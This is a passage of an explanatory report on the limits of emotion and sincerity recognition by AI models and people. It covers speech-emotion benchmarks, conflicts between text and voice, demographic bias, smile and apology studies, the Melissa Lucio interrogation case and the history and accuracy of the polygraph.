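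Voting also hides disagreement. If two listeners hear joy, two hear surprise and one hears fear, a tie-breaking rule picks the "correct" answer. A classifier that Giordano and colleagues trained on the winning votes matched those votes on 92% of the clips where all five listeners agreed, but on only 48% of the ties. Training on the full spread of votes brought the models' probabilities closer to the listeners' votes but barely improved the top answer. Giordano and colleagues recommend that testers state which kind of label a model is meant to predict and report how far the listeners agreed, but they do not rank one kind above the others. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) argues that differences between annotators carry information that majority voting discards.

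The labels listed in VoxEmo record either the emotion speakers were told to act or annotators' judgments, not what the speakers felt. All seven of its less controlled collections have annotators' labels, and for 24 of its 28 acted collections it lists only the instructed emotion. El-Tawil and colleagues knew of only two audio collections in which speakers rated their own valence and arousal, and one of those consists of acted conversations.

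A high score therefore usually means that a model agrees with observers or with a script. Suppose annotators label 100 clips, and their labels match the speakers' own reports on 60 of them. A model then matches the annotators on 90. Its agreement with the speakers is not 90%, and the two figures do not determine exactly what it is:

- In the worst case, the model's 10 departures from the annotators all fall among the 60 clips they got right. The model then matches the speakers on 50.
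- In the best case, all 10 fall among the 40 clips the annotators got wrong, and the model gives the speaker's own label each time. It then matches the speakers on 70.
- If the model's departures are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes, it agrees with annotators and speakers together on 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the clips. It can match the speakers on at most another 4% by chance, so its agreement with them is between 54% and 58%.

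A model that copied the annotators perfectly would score 100% on the benchmark but 60% when checked against the speakers. Once a model closely matches its annotators, raising its benchmark score may not make it any better at identifying what people feel.

Adding some self-reports to the training data can make a model worse at inferring how speakers feel. El-Tawil and colleagues started with an audio model trained on listeners' ratings and trained it further on actors' ratings of their own performances. The agreement between its predictions and ordinary speakers' reports of how positive or negative they felt fell from 0.26 to 0.04, where 1 is perfect. They suggest that what the model learned from actors did not carry over to natural speech.

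### Scores on acted and everyday material

Models do much better on acted speech than on everyday speech, even when the labels suit them. The table gives recent benchmark results. The rows use different measures and lists of emotions, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Material | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 acted speech collections (Zhang and colleagues, VoxEmo) | Qwen2-Audio, trained on each collection | Macro-F1 of 66.0 on average |
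| 7 collections from podcasts, television and online media (Zhang and colleagues, VoxEmo) | Qwen2-Audio, trained on each collection | Macro-F1 of 40.1 on average |
| Podcast speech, 5 emotions (Zhao and colleagues) | 3 open models, prompted only | Average sensitivity of 27% to 37%, against 20% for guessing |
| Photographs of faces, 5 emotions (Zhao and colleagues) | The same 3 models | Average sensitivity of 49% to 64%, against 20% for guessing |

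The gap between acted and everyday speech is probably larger than the first two rows suggest, because some of the "everyday" material is also acted. One of the seven collections, MELD, consists of lines from the sitcom *Friends*. Training on a dataset can also raise a model's scores on it, and the training data for Audio Flamingo 3, the other model in VoxEmo, included MELD.

*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 11,072 face images from four collections. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 61.55% correct, compared with 12.5% to 14.3% for guessing. Most models recognized happiness well, but nearly all did poorly on contempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only 23.23%, because it tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry. An assistant that took such an answer to mean the person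 was calm would be inferring an emotion from poor image quality. Google and OpenAI have since replaced these models, so current ones may do better.

Scores can also drop when a model is tested on data from a different source than its training data. *SpEmoC* (2026) reports weighted F1 scores, in which common emotions count for more. A model trained on MELD scored 58.85 on other MELD clips but 25.97 on a newer collection, SpEmoC. A model trained on SpEmoC fell from 53.37 to 30.73 on MELD. Scores do not always drop, and a model trained on a third collection, CAER, did better on MELD than on CAER itself. But developers cannot assume that a published score will hold for their own users.

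### When the words and the voice disagree

A model can score well at recognizing emotion in speech from the words alone. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that models given only a transcript matched models given only the sound, and often beat them. In ordinary conversation, words and tone usually convey the same emotion, so a benchmark score may not show which one a model is using.

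*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested tone separately from words, in one case by using recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones. From the sound alone, five models named the emotion correctly 16.5% to 34.9% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%. With laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, they scored 15.7% to 22.7%, less than a program that always gave the most common answer. An assistant faces the same problem when a user says "fine" in a flat voice, because most of the evidence about the user's feelings is in the tone.

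Models also tend to follow written text when it contradicts the voice. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave six models recordings paired with conflicting text, such as a claim that the speaker was male when the voice was female. On average, the models followed the text 78% of the time.

In one of the models, Qwen2-Audio, the researchers could recover the speaker's gender from the processed sound with 100% accuracy, so the model had the information but did not use it. When they blocked the paths through which the false claim influenced the answer, the model followed the text 38% of the time, down from 100%. This analysis covered only one model and only gender, which is easier to detect than emotion.

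The preference is weaker when the conflict concerns what was said rather than how it was said. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) told models to trust a recording over a written text that contradicted it. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the text 16.6% of the time and GPT-4o 23.2%. When Billa replaced the recording with its transcript, the rates fell to 1.6% and 0.9%. The models were therefore worse at using spoken words than the same words in writing.

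All these experiments staged the conflict. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, instead measured how far words and voice diverge in existing recordings, and asked whether models make more mistakes when the gap is large. They used three collections:

- eNTERFACE'05, with 1,287 clips of people speaking sentences written to express an emotion
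- MELD, with 2,074 usable lines from *Friends*
- CMU-MOSEI, with 4,211 clips from online videos in which people give their opinions

To score a clip, the researchers looked up each word in a dictionary of human ratings for valence, arousal and dominance, and averaged the ratings. A speech model estimated the same three values from the sound. The distance *d* between the two sets of values measures how much they differ. If the words "great, thanks" scored (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the voice scored (−0.3, −0.1, 0.1), *d* would be √(0.9² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.95.

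Jing and Laban then fitted two overlapping bell curves to the distances in the training clips, one centred on small gaps and one on large gaps. The incongruence score is the probability that a clip belongs to the large-gap curve:

p = π₂N₂(d) / (π₁N₁(d) + π₂N₂(d))

N₁ and N₂ are the heights of the small-gap and large-gap curves at distance *d*, and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of clips that belong to each. As a check, two people judged whether words and voice conflicted in 180 of the eNTERFACE clips. Their judgments correlated with the score at 0.65, although the two raters agreed only moderately.

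The models were OpenAI's GPT-audio, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio (with a later Qwen model for MELD and CMU-MOSEI) and Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Voice. Each chose an emotion from a list, given either the transcript alone or the transcript and the recording. With the recording and the more detailed prompt, GPT-audio was right on 94% of the eNTERFACE clips whose words and voice agreed and 85% of those where they conflicted. The figures for Qwen2-Audio were 70% and 53%. GLM-4-Voice showed no consistent pattern, and adding the recording did not improve its accuracy.

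The main analysis adjusted for other differences between clips, such as their length and labelled emotion. When GPT-audio received the recording, each standard-deviation increase in incongruence multiplied the odds of an error by 1.25 on eNTERFACE, 1.15 on MELD and 1.20 on CMU-MOSEI. These effects are modest. An odds ratio of 1.25 would raise an error rate from 20% to about 24%.

Three conventional classifiers that Jing and Laban trained on the six numbers behind the score (three from the words and three from the voice) showed the opposite pattern. They were 85% to 96% accurate on eNTERFACE and did better when words and voice conflicted. If some emotions in a collection tend to combine certain kinds of words with certain kinds of voice, a large gap between the two can itself be a clue, which a classifier can learn from labelled examples. Jing and Laban suggest that the language models go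 wrong in combining the two channels, but note that the classifiers were trained on the task while the language models had only a prompt.

The evidence that conflict itself causes the errors is uneven. On CMU-MOSEI, GPT-audio made more errors on high-scoring clips even when it read only the transcript (odds ratio 1.22). The voice could not have caused those errors, so the clips may simply be harder. The effect on CMU-MOSEI also disappeared when Jing and Laban counted the model's unusable answers as errors, and the effect on MELD disappeared when different software scored the voices. On both collections, only GPT-audio showed a statistically clear effect. The best support comes from eNTERFACE, where a higher score was associated with fewer errors when GPT-audio read only the transcript and more errors when it also heard the voice.

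Peng and colleagues built a harder test, in which the voice always contradicts the words. They used a language model to write scenes, such as a person forced to wish someone they dislike a happy birthday, and speech software to voice the lines. Human checkers kept 378 clips. Qwen2.5-Omni, another Alibaba model, got 34.66% of them right, compared with 75.35% on RAVDESS, a collection of acted speech.

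Trained classifiers also did badly on this test, which seems to contradict Jing and Laban. A classifier built on HuBERT scored 80.10% on one acted collection but 32.90% on this test. It had trained on other material from the acted collection, but not on clips like those in the test. It also scored only 34.36% on another unfamiliar collection, which had no deliberate conflict, so most of its drop may come from the change of material. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 70.64% on that unfamiliar collection, so conflict, or perhaps the synthetic speech, is a likelier cause of its failure on this test.

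Training can teach a model to use tone. *SpeechSense* (2026) trained models on recordings chosen because the speaker's delivery, rather than the words, conveys their attitude. The best model given the recordings reached 56.95% accuracy, compared with 26.76% for the best model given only the text. Peng and colleagues' own system, which processes words and sound separately before combining them, reached 59.38% on the clips where tone contradicts the words. The tendency to follow the words is therefore specific to particular models, and developers can reduce it.

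A model that ignores the flat tone of "fine" makes an error on an emotion benchmark, but ignoring the tone might work better for judging whether the user gave permission, since "fine" was the user's reply to the question.

### Whose faces and voices cause more errors?

An average score can obscure large differences between groups of people. The best-known evidence on race comes from a 2018 test of two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on photographs of professional basketball players. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) includes the test in its analysis of AI incidents. Both services assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players who were smiling to the same degree. These results apply to the 2018 versions of the products.

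More recent audits still find racial differences. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) found higher error rates for people with dark skin and for people whom observers saw as non-white. It cites earlier research suggesting that much of the difference comes from having too few images of some groups in the training data.

*Faces of Fairness* (2025) compared seven models by age, gender and race, and found the largest differences for race and the smallest for age. Two models built for facial expressions were highly accurate overall but ranked only in the middle for fairness. The ranking also depended on the definition of fairness. ResNet did best on three of four measures, but CLIP did best on treatment equality, which compares the balance between missed cases and false alarms across groups. A company could therefore choose a measure that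 made its product look fair.

Audits that compare a model's answers with human labels can miss a bias that both share. Studies cited in the audit of datasets found that people tend to judge expressions more negatively when they see the other person as belonging to a different race, and that they are more likely to see Black schoolchildren as angry than white ones. If annotators wrongly label a Black man's neutral face "angry" and a model learns to do the same, the test counts the model's answer as correct. Only a criterion independent of observers, such as the man's own report, could expose the mistake.

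Culture and language raise the same difficulty. Listeners in the cross-cultural voice experiments became less accurate as their own language became less like the speaker's, so annotators from one country may mislabel speakers from another. The models' training data also favors some languages. In VoxEmo, transcripts helped Qwen2-Audio on the less controlled collections, which were mostly in English and Mandarin, with the exception of one in Urdu. Zhang and colleagues link this to the small amount of speech in such languages in the models' training data. When a speaker has an accent, the software may get the words wrong and may also mistake the accent's normal melody for emotion. A single accuracy figure for a language would not show how often either error happens.

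Some medical conditions change facial and vocal signals. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face and make speech quieter and more monotonous, so software may output "neutral" or "sad" whatever the person feels. Facial palsy weakens or paralyses facial muscles, usually on one side. A happy person with this condition may raise only one corner of the mouth, which resembles the expression Ekman associated with contempt. Autistic people's expressions and intonation often differ from those of non-autistic people, who can find them hard to interpret. Non-autistic annotators who misread them would pass those errors on to the model.

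These are reasons to expect errors, but they do not show how common the errors are. Standard datasets drawn from web images, television and podcasts generally do not record whether a person is autistic or has Parkinson's disease or facial palsy, so a good average score on them does not show that a system works for any of these groups. Because these groups are a small share of all users, a system could misread most people in them and still score well overall.

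## Can software tell a sincere smile or apology from an insincere one?

People can be insincere without saying anything false. A guest who smiles at an unwanted present makes no factual claim, and neither does an airline agent who says "sorry" for a delay without regretting it. To judge their sincerity, an observer would need to know whether the guest is pleased and the agent regrets the delay. Researchers have mostly tested software on easier questions, such as whether an experimenter told someone to smile or how sincere an apology sounded to listeners.

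### The Duchenne smile

Guillaume Duchenne, a French neurologist who studied faces by stimulating their muscles with electricity, described the smile now named after him in 1862. In this smile, one muscle pulls up the corners of the lips, and another, which circles the eye, lifts the cheek, narrows the eye and wrinkles the skin at its outer corner. Duchenne believed that people can move the first muscle at will but that only real joy moves the second. If he was right, software could detect a false smile by measuring a single action unit, the raised cheek.

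In an early study from 1990, Paul Ekman, Richard Davidson and Wallace Friesen recorded people watching pleasant and unpleasant films alone. Duchenne smiles, unlike other smiles, were more common during the pleasant films and were associated with reports of positive feeling.

Later studies found that people can raise their cheeks on request, as in a Duchenne smile. In 2009 Eva Krumhuber and Antony Manstead compared people who smiled at amusing material with people who posed a smile, and saw similar numbers of Duchenne smiles in both groups. In 2013 Sarah Gunnery, Judith Hall and Mollie Ruben found that many people could produce a Duchenne smile while acting out a scene or copying a photograph.

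Raised cheeks may also partly result from smiling hard, because a strong pull on the lip corners pushes the cheeks up. Jeffrey Girard and colleagues tested this in 2021 on 751 smiles from 136 people, whose tasks were meant to cause amusement, embarrassment, fear or pain. Tightening around the eyes gave some information about how positive people said they felt, but other features of the smile gave the same information. The tightening was more informative about how positive the smilers looked to observers. So a system that relies on raised cheeks will tend to agree with observers, who rely on them too, and will miss happy people who don't show them, like most of the judo winners described earlier.

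### Posed, spontaneous and polite smiles

Software is fairly good at telling posed smiles from spontaneous ones, mainly because the two differ in timing. In 2004 Jeffrey Cohn and Karen Schmidt found that spontaneous smiles were smaller than posed ones and that their size and duration were more consistently related. A simple classifier using the size and timing of each smile's onset was right 93% of the time. In 2012 Hamdi Dibeklioğlu, Albert Ali Salah and Theo Gevers collected 1,240 smiles from 400 people, who either watched funny videos or posed a smile as realistically as they could. Their classifier was right about 87% of the time.

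In these experiments, the researchers know which smiles were posed because they know whom they told to smile. But outside the laboratory, people smile to greet a neighbour, soften a refusal or hide irritation, often without deciding to. Such smiles can be spontaneous even when the person isn't enjoying anything.

People can smile spontaneously without being happy. In a 2012 study by Ehsan Hoque, Daniel McDuff and Rosalind Picard, about 90% of people asked to act frustrated did not smile, but when the researchers actually frustrated people, about 90% smiled while reporting that they were frustrated. A detector of posed smiles could correctly classify these smiles as spontaneous, but an assistant that took "spontaneous" to mean "pleased" would be wrong about nearly all of them.

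The same researchers trained a classifier to tell the frustrated smiles from smiles of delight by how the smiles changed over time. It was right 92% of the time, while human judges did worse than chance on the frustrated smiles. Software can pick up differences that people miss. But the classifier only had to choose between two situations that the researchers had created, and it may have learned partly how people move in each. Its accuracy on a polite smile at a shop counter is unknown.

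A polite smile can also be sincere, depending, as with promises and thanks, on what it expresses. If a shop assistant smiles at a customer and wishes them well but is not amused, the smile is insincere only if it was supposed to express amusement.

People have a reason to smile when something depends on it. Northeastern Global News reports that in 2020 a subsidiary of the camera company Canon fitted its Beijing office with doors that opened when someone smiled. An employee would have had to smile to get to her desk, whatever her mood.

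### The apology contest

In 2016 the speech-technology conference Interspeech included sincerity in its yearly contest for software that estimates speakers' traits and states. *The INTERSPEECH 2016 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and colleagues, 2016) describes the recordings and rules. The idea came from *A Sincere Apology*, a 2015 art installation in New York initiated by Alice Baird, one of the organisers, in which visitors took part in a choreographed version of the rating task.

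The organisers used recordings of 32 people, 15 men and 17 women, reading six sentences. The shortest was "Sorry." Others were apologies for causing offence or for "everything I have done to you", and the last was a polite refusal of an offer. Each person read every sentence in a monotone, with varied pitch, slowly and fast. This produced 911 usable clips, about 72 minutes of speech.

At least 13 listeners rated each clip from 0 (not sincere at all) to 4 (extremely sincere). Some listeners give higher marks than others, so the organisers put each person's ratings on a common scale before averaging them. Contestants trained their software on 655 clips from 22 speakers, then used it to predict the average ratings of 256 clips from the other ten speakers.

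The organisers scored the predictions by Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares two orderings of the same clips. If *d* is the difference between a clip's two ranks and *n* is the number of clips, then, when no clips tie:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose listeners rank four clips 1, 2, 3, 4 and the software ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A ρ of 1 means the orderings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Only the order counts, so software could score 1 even if listeners found every apology unconvincing.

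The organisers' baseline, a standard program that calculated 6,373 acoustic measurements for each clip, scored 0.602 on the ten test speakers. Two later attempts did worse. In *Speaker Sincerity Detection based on Covariance Feature Vectors and Ensemble Methods*, Senoussaoui, Cardinal and colleagues (2019) added measurements of how features of the sound vary together. In *Sincerity in Acted Speech*, Baird, Coutinho and colleagues turned each recording into an image of its frequencies and ran it through an image-recognition network.

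| System | ρ in cross-validation | ρ on the ten test speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Schuller and colleagues, baseline | 0.474 | 0.602 |
| Senoussaoui and colleagues, new measurements alone | 0.514 | 0.451 |
| Senoussaoui and colleagues, best combination | 0.562 | 0.547 |
| Baird and colleagues, best image-network version | 0.594 | 0.487 |

The middle column shows results from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a model on some speakers and test it on the rest. The studies did this in different ways, so these results are only roughly comparable. All three newer systems beat the baseline in cross-validation but lost to it on the test speakers. The test included only ten people, so a result may depend heavily on who they were. Senoussaoui and colleagues also found that different measurements worked best for different speakers. Choosing the best set of measurements for each training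 speaker in hindsight would have brought ρ to 0.740.

Baird and colleagues also tested classifiers that sorted clips into "sincere" and "not sincere." They labeled a clip "sincere" if its average rating was above zero on the common scale, roughly the middle of the collection. Their best classifier scored 79.2%, the average of the shares of sincere and not-sincere clips it identified correctly. The best score on the original test speakers was 70.2%. The labels are relative, so a clip could count as "not sincere" just because other readers sounded more convincing.

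None of these scores measures whether a speaker was sorry. The speakers were reading a script in a recording booth, and nobody recorded whether they regretted anything. The question put to listeners, as Baird and colleagues give it, was "How sincere was the apology you just heard?" Another entry in the contest has an accurate title, *Automatic Estimation of Perceived Sincerity from Spoken Language* (2016). (The contest's separate task on lying did have a criterion outside the listeners' heads, because an experiment had assigned some speakers to lie.)

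A skilled actor should therefore score high. Baird and colleagues note that someone who delivers a convincing apology may feel no moral responsibility. A man who deeply regrets hurting his sister may just as easily score low if Parkinson's disease has flattened his voice. Schuller and colleagues cite evidence that a foreign accent can make speakers sound less credible, and they suggest that a listener's own dialect affects how sincere a voice seems. A model trained on listeners' ratings would learn these tendencies.

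Software like this could still help a speaker predict how an apology is likely to come across. Company heads already hire voice coaches to sound more sincere, according to Baird and colleagues. But a speaker who practised to raise the software's score would learn to sound sorry, making the score even weaker evidence of regret.

### Sarcasm

Sarcastic speakers also say things they do not mean, but they usually want the listener to notice. Someone who says "great job" after an assistant deletes the wrong file expects the listener to reject the literal meaning, whereas someone making an insincere apology hopes the listener will believe it. Success at detecting sarcasm is therefore poor evidence that software could detect a false apology.

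Tone alone is often not enough to tell whether someone is sincere. In 2006, Joseph Tepperman, David Traum and Shrikanth Narayanan studied people saying "yeah, right" in telephone conversations. Prosody alone did not reveal whether the speaker was being sarcastic, but a classifier did about as well as a human annotator when it combined finer detail about the sound with context, such as whether anyone laughed.

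Combining words, voice and video helps somewhat. In 2019 Santiago Castro and colleagues released MUStARD, a collection of 690 clips from television comedies, half of them sarcastic. Using more than one of these channels cut the error rate by up to 12.9% compared with using one alone, which would bring an error rate of 30% down to about 26%. SpeechSense's results on attitude showed that newer speech models can gain more from the voice when the recordings are chosen for their vocal cues. But comedy actors deliver sarcasm so that an audience will catch it, and a tired user muttering "great" at a phone may give far fewer clues.

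### Reading guilt in an interrogation room

People already judge remorse and guilt from posture and gaze, sometimes with serious consequences. In 2007 Melissa Lucio's two-year-old daughter, Mariah, died of a head injury in Harlingen, Texas. Lucio said Mariah had fallen down a flight of stairs. Police suspected abuse and questioned Lucio, who was pregnant with twins, that night. The Texas Tribune (2022) reports that for about three hours she denied abusing Mariah, then began to agree with Victor Escalon, a Texas Ranger (a state police investigator) who spoke to her softly and reassuringly.

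At Lucio's trial, Escalon told the jury that he had known she "did something" before he asked her any questions. When he entered the room, Lucio had her head down and was not looking at the investigator. Escalon said that she was ashamed, and that slouched shoulders and an averted gaze are among the most common signs of someone "hiding the truth". An innocent person, he said, would be offended and want to clear her name. The jury convicted Lucio, and she received a death sentence. Her lawyers quote his testimony in a 2022 court filing, the *First Subsequent Application for Writ of Habeas Corpus*.

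Escalon made the same chain of inferences that an assistant would make from a flat "fine". He took a visible posture as shame, decided what the shame was about and concluded that she was guilty. But a mother whose child has just died might also lower her head from grief, exhaustion or fear. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of guilty people and 50% of innocent people slump in such an interview. An observer who first thought guilt and innocence equally likely should put the chance of guilt at about 55% after seeing the slump. To be certain, as Escalon was, the observer would have to know that innocent people almost never slump.

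Lucio's lawyers obtained a declaration from Lisa Feldman Barrett, the constructionist psychologist, who called Escalon's claim scientifically baseless. The filing describes her view of emotion as a consensus, which overstates the agreement among psychologists. But her criticism of Escalon's claim does not depend on her own theory, because leading basic emotion theorists also deny that expressions and emotions correspond one to one. The psychologist Saul Kassin, writing about the case in *False confessions a current matter of life and death*, says research has consistently found that cues such as posture and eye contact do not help separate truth from deception.

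The courts have disagreed about the case. In 2022 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, halted Lucio's execution two days before it was scheduled and ordered a review. In 2024 Arturo Nelson, her trial judge, found her "actually innocent". According to The Texas Tribune, he also found a scientific consensus that nobody can tell from demeanour whether someone is telling the truth, and he counted Escalon's testimony among the false evidence that had affected the verdict.

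The appeals court rejected the innocence finding on 24 September 2026. *Lower court's findings on Melissa Lucio's innocence struck down* (Runnels, 2026) reports that the court declined to adopt any of Nelson's findings, saying they were often unsupported, and that four of the nine judges dissented. In December the district attorney asked for an execution date of 8 April 2027. *Melissa Lucio's attorneys oppose Cameron County DA's request for April 2027 execution* (KRGV, 2026) reports that Lucio's lawyers oppose the request and are seeking review by the US Supreme Court.

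No software took part in Lucio's interrogation, but a developer could easily build Escalon's rule into a program. If officers labelled the training and test videos, the model could reproduce their mistakes and still score well, as emotion models can with annotators' labels. Using jury verdicts as labels might not solve this problem. Lucio's verdict, for example, is not an independent check on Escalon's reading of her posture, because the jury heard him explain it before deciding.

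## What does the history of the polygraph show?

The inventors of the polygraph wanted to replace judgments like Escalon's reading of Melissa Lucio's posture with measurements of the body. A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure while they answer questions, and an examiner uses the recording to decide whether they are lying. Researchers have found no bodily pattern that identifies lying, just as they have found none that identifies anger. The fullest review of the evidence, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), concluded that many things besides deception cause the responses the machine measures. Police and governments have nevertheless used the polygraph for about a century.

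### A century of use

In 1914 the Italian psychologist Vittorio Benussi published a study of how breathing changes when people lie. A year later William Marston, an American psychologist and lawyer, devised a lie test that used blood pressure readings. John Larson, a physiologist who worked for the police in Berkeley, California, built on both ideas. His 1921 machine recorded blood pressure, heart rate and breathing continuously.

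Larson's protégé Leonarde Keeler made the machine portable and in 1938 added a measure of the skin's electrical properties, which change with sweating. *A review of the polygraph* (Synnott, Dietzel and Ioannou, 2015) says Keeler cared more about commercial success than research. He patented his machine, founded a polygraph school and played himself in the 1948 film *Call Northside 777*.

Courts were sceptical from the start. In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to admit the result of a blood pressure test that Marston had given to James Frye, a murder defendant. The court required a scientific technique to have "gained general acceptance" in its field. This rule, the Frye standard, governed much scientific evidence in the United States until the Supreme Court adopted a different test for federal courts in 1993. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph results in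 military trials. Most courts still exclude them, according to NewsNation's *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation*.

Congress was also sceptical. In 1965 a committee examined a proposal to screen federal employees and concluded that "there is no lie detector, neither man nor machine." In 1983 President Reagan authorised all federal agencies to use the polygraph on employees suspected of leaking secrets, but withdrew the order within three months after protests and a critical review. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 barred most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests. It made exceptions for some security and drug companies and for certain theft investigations, and it did not apply to government employers.

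Government screening continued to grow. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) reported that the Defense Department's polygraph tests had more than doubled in a decade, to over 43,000 a year, most of them to screen applicants and employees. *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (Michigan Public, 2025) reported that the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department were using the tests to look for leakers. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reported that in September 2026 investigators tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers.

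### The comparison question test

Most of these examinations use the comparison question test, which John Reid, another founder of a polygraph school, developed in the 1940s. Suppose a bank is missing $500 and suspects one of its tellers. The examiner would usually proceed as follows:

1. The examiner interviews the teller and goes over every question in advance, so that surprise does not cause a reaction.
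2. The relevant questions concern the theft, such as "Did you take the $500?"
3. The comparison questions concern vague misconduct in the past, such as "Before you worked here, did you ever take something that wasn't yours?" Almost everyone has. But the examiner gives the teller the impression that admitting it would look bad, so she says no, and is probably lying or at least uneasy about her answer.
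4. The examiner asks the questions several times, mixed with neutral ones, while the machine records.
5. The examiner compares the teller's reactions. Stronger reactions to the relevant questions count as a sign of deception, and stronger reactions to the comparison questions count as a sign of honesty.

In a common scoring system, the examiner scores each pair of reactions from −3 (much stronger to the relevant question) to +3 (much stronger to the comparison question) and adds up the scores. A total of −6 or below counts as "deceptive", +6 or above as "truthful", and anything in between as inconclusive.

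Some people sweat more than others, and most people are nervous during a polygraph test, so a strong reaction to one question means little by itself. The examiner can use the comparison questions to allow for the teller's general nervousness, because they show how she reacts to other questions.

But the examiner cannot correct for fear of a particular question. An honest teller knows that she could lose her job over the question about the $500, but probably not over the question about her past. If she is afraid that the bank will wrongly blame her, her heart may race and her palms may sweat when she hears the relevant question, just as a thief's might. The National Research Council considers it plausible that fear of a false accusation produces responses that resemble a liar's. A thief could also pass if the comparison question reminded him of something that worried him more.

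This is another reverse inference, so even if most liars react more strongly to the relevant questions, the examiner still needs to know how often honest people do.

Synnott and colleagues report that in 1977 Reid and his colleague Fred Inbau offered a different defence of the test. They called the examiner the real lie detector, which made the scientific criticism of the machine seem irrelevant. But people do barely better than chance at spotting lies, and criminal investigators do no better than anyone else. If the examiner is the real detector, the polygraph has not solved the problem its inventors set out to solve.

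### Testing for recognition

The concealed information test uses the same machine to detect recognition instead of lying. Suppose the thief took the $500 from a green bag, and only the thief and the investigators know this. The examiner asks the teller whether the money was in a red box, a blue envelope, a green bag, a brown wallet or a white folder. People tend to react physically when they notice something new or significant, which psychologists call an orienting response. A teller who knows about the green bag should therefore react most strongly to that option, while one who doesn't know has no reason to react to it more than to the others, however frightened she is.

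This design allows the examiner to calculate how often an innocent person would fail. With five equally plausible options, an innocent teller has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most strongly to the correct one. Suppose the examiner asks six such questions about different details and counts four or more correct reactions as a fail. If the questions are independent, the probability that an innocent teller fails is

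P = Σ C(6, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(6−*k*), summed over *k* = 4, 5 and 6

which is about 1.7%. Here C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the six questions. No such calculation is possible for the comparison question test, because nobody knows in advance how much a given honest person will fear the relevant questions.

The calculation fails if the teller learned about the green bag from a newspaper or the police. The test can also miss a thief who never noticed the bag's colour. And recognising the bag doesn't prove guilt, because a colleague who found it empty would recognise it too.

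Scientists have generally rated the concealed information test more highly than the comparison question test. In a 1997 survey that Synnott and colleagues cite, 77% of members of a society of psychophysiologists considered it scientifically sound, compared with 36% for the comparison question test. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, in *The Guilty Knowledge Test (GKT) as an Application of Psychophysiology*, complain that the controversy over the polygraph has focused almost entirely on the comparison question test and that the concealed information test has received too little attention.

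The concealed information test is of little use for screening employees, though, because an examiner who does not know whether anyone has spied has no secret details to ask about.

### What the National Research Council found

The Council, part of the US National Academies, conducted its 2003 review for the Department of Energy, which was screening staff at its laboratories. The review found 52 laboratory datasets of acceptable quality, covering 3,099 examinations. Participants were typically students, military trainees or other volunteers, and many experiments used mock crimes, so the researchers knew who was lying.

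The median accuracy index was 0.86. This index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. A test no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect test scores 1.

The percentage of people the test classifies correctly differs from the index because it also depends on how many of them are lying and how suspicious a chart must look before the examiner fails someone. The Council's illustrations assume that the scores of liars and of truthful people form bell curves of the same width. On that assumption, a test with an index of 0.86 that wrongly flags 10% of truthful people catches about 60% of liars. If half the examinees are lying and the examiner chooses the threshold that minimises errors, the test classifies about 78% of them correctly.

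The results varied widely. Among studies in which examiners wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, the share of liars they caught ranged from 43% to 100%. The Council examined the studies' size, quality and funding, among other things, but found little that explained the variation. Concealed information tests had a slightly higher median index than comparison question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference was not statistically significant.

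Evidence from real investigations was scarcer. Only seven field studies, covering 582 tests, met the Council's minimum standards, and their median index was 0.89. The Council thought both sets of figures probably overstated how well the polygraph works in ordinary use. It compared the polygraph to a medical test, which seldom performs as well in general use as in its first trials, when experts apply it to clear-cut cases. Examiners also usually know something about the case beforehand, and one who already believes the teller is guilty may conduct the test in a way that makes her more likely to fail.

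Polygraph examiners argue that laboratory studies understate accuracy because volunteers have little to lose. A real thief has more reason to worry about the relevant questions, so his reactions should be stronger. But an innocent suspect also has more to fear in a real investigation. The Council could not settle the matter from the data because only one laboratory study had stakes that mattered to participants outside the polygraph room, and it was too small to be useful.

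Determined liars may also do better than these figures suggest, because most of the participants had no training in how to beat the test. The National Research Council found that people can deliberately alter every response the polygraph measures, and that enough research exists to suggest they can learn to do it successfully. Training would be most useful to the people governments most want to catch, because a foreign intelligence service has the time and money to prepare its spies.

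The Council concluded that, when people haven't been trained to beat the test and the questions concern a specific incident, polygraph tests distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". A later review, *Lie Detection*, finds that physiological methods do better than judgments from nonverbal behaviour but fall well below the standard of proof in a criminal trial.

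### When a confession is the proof

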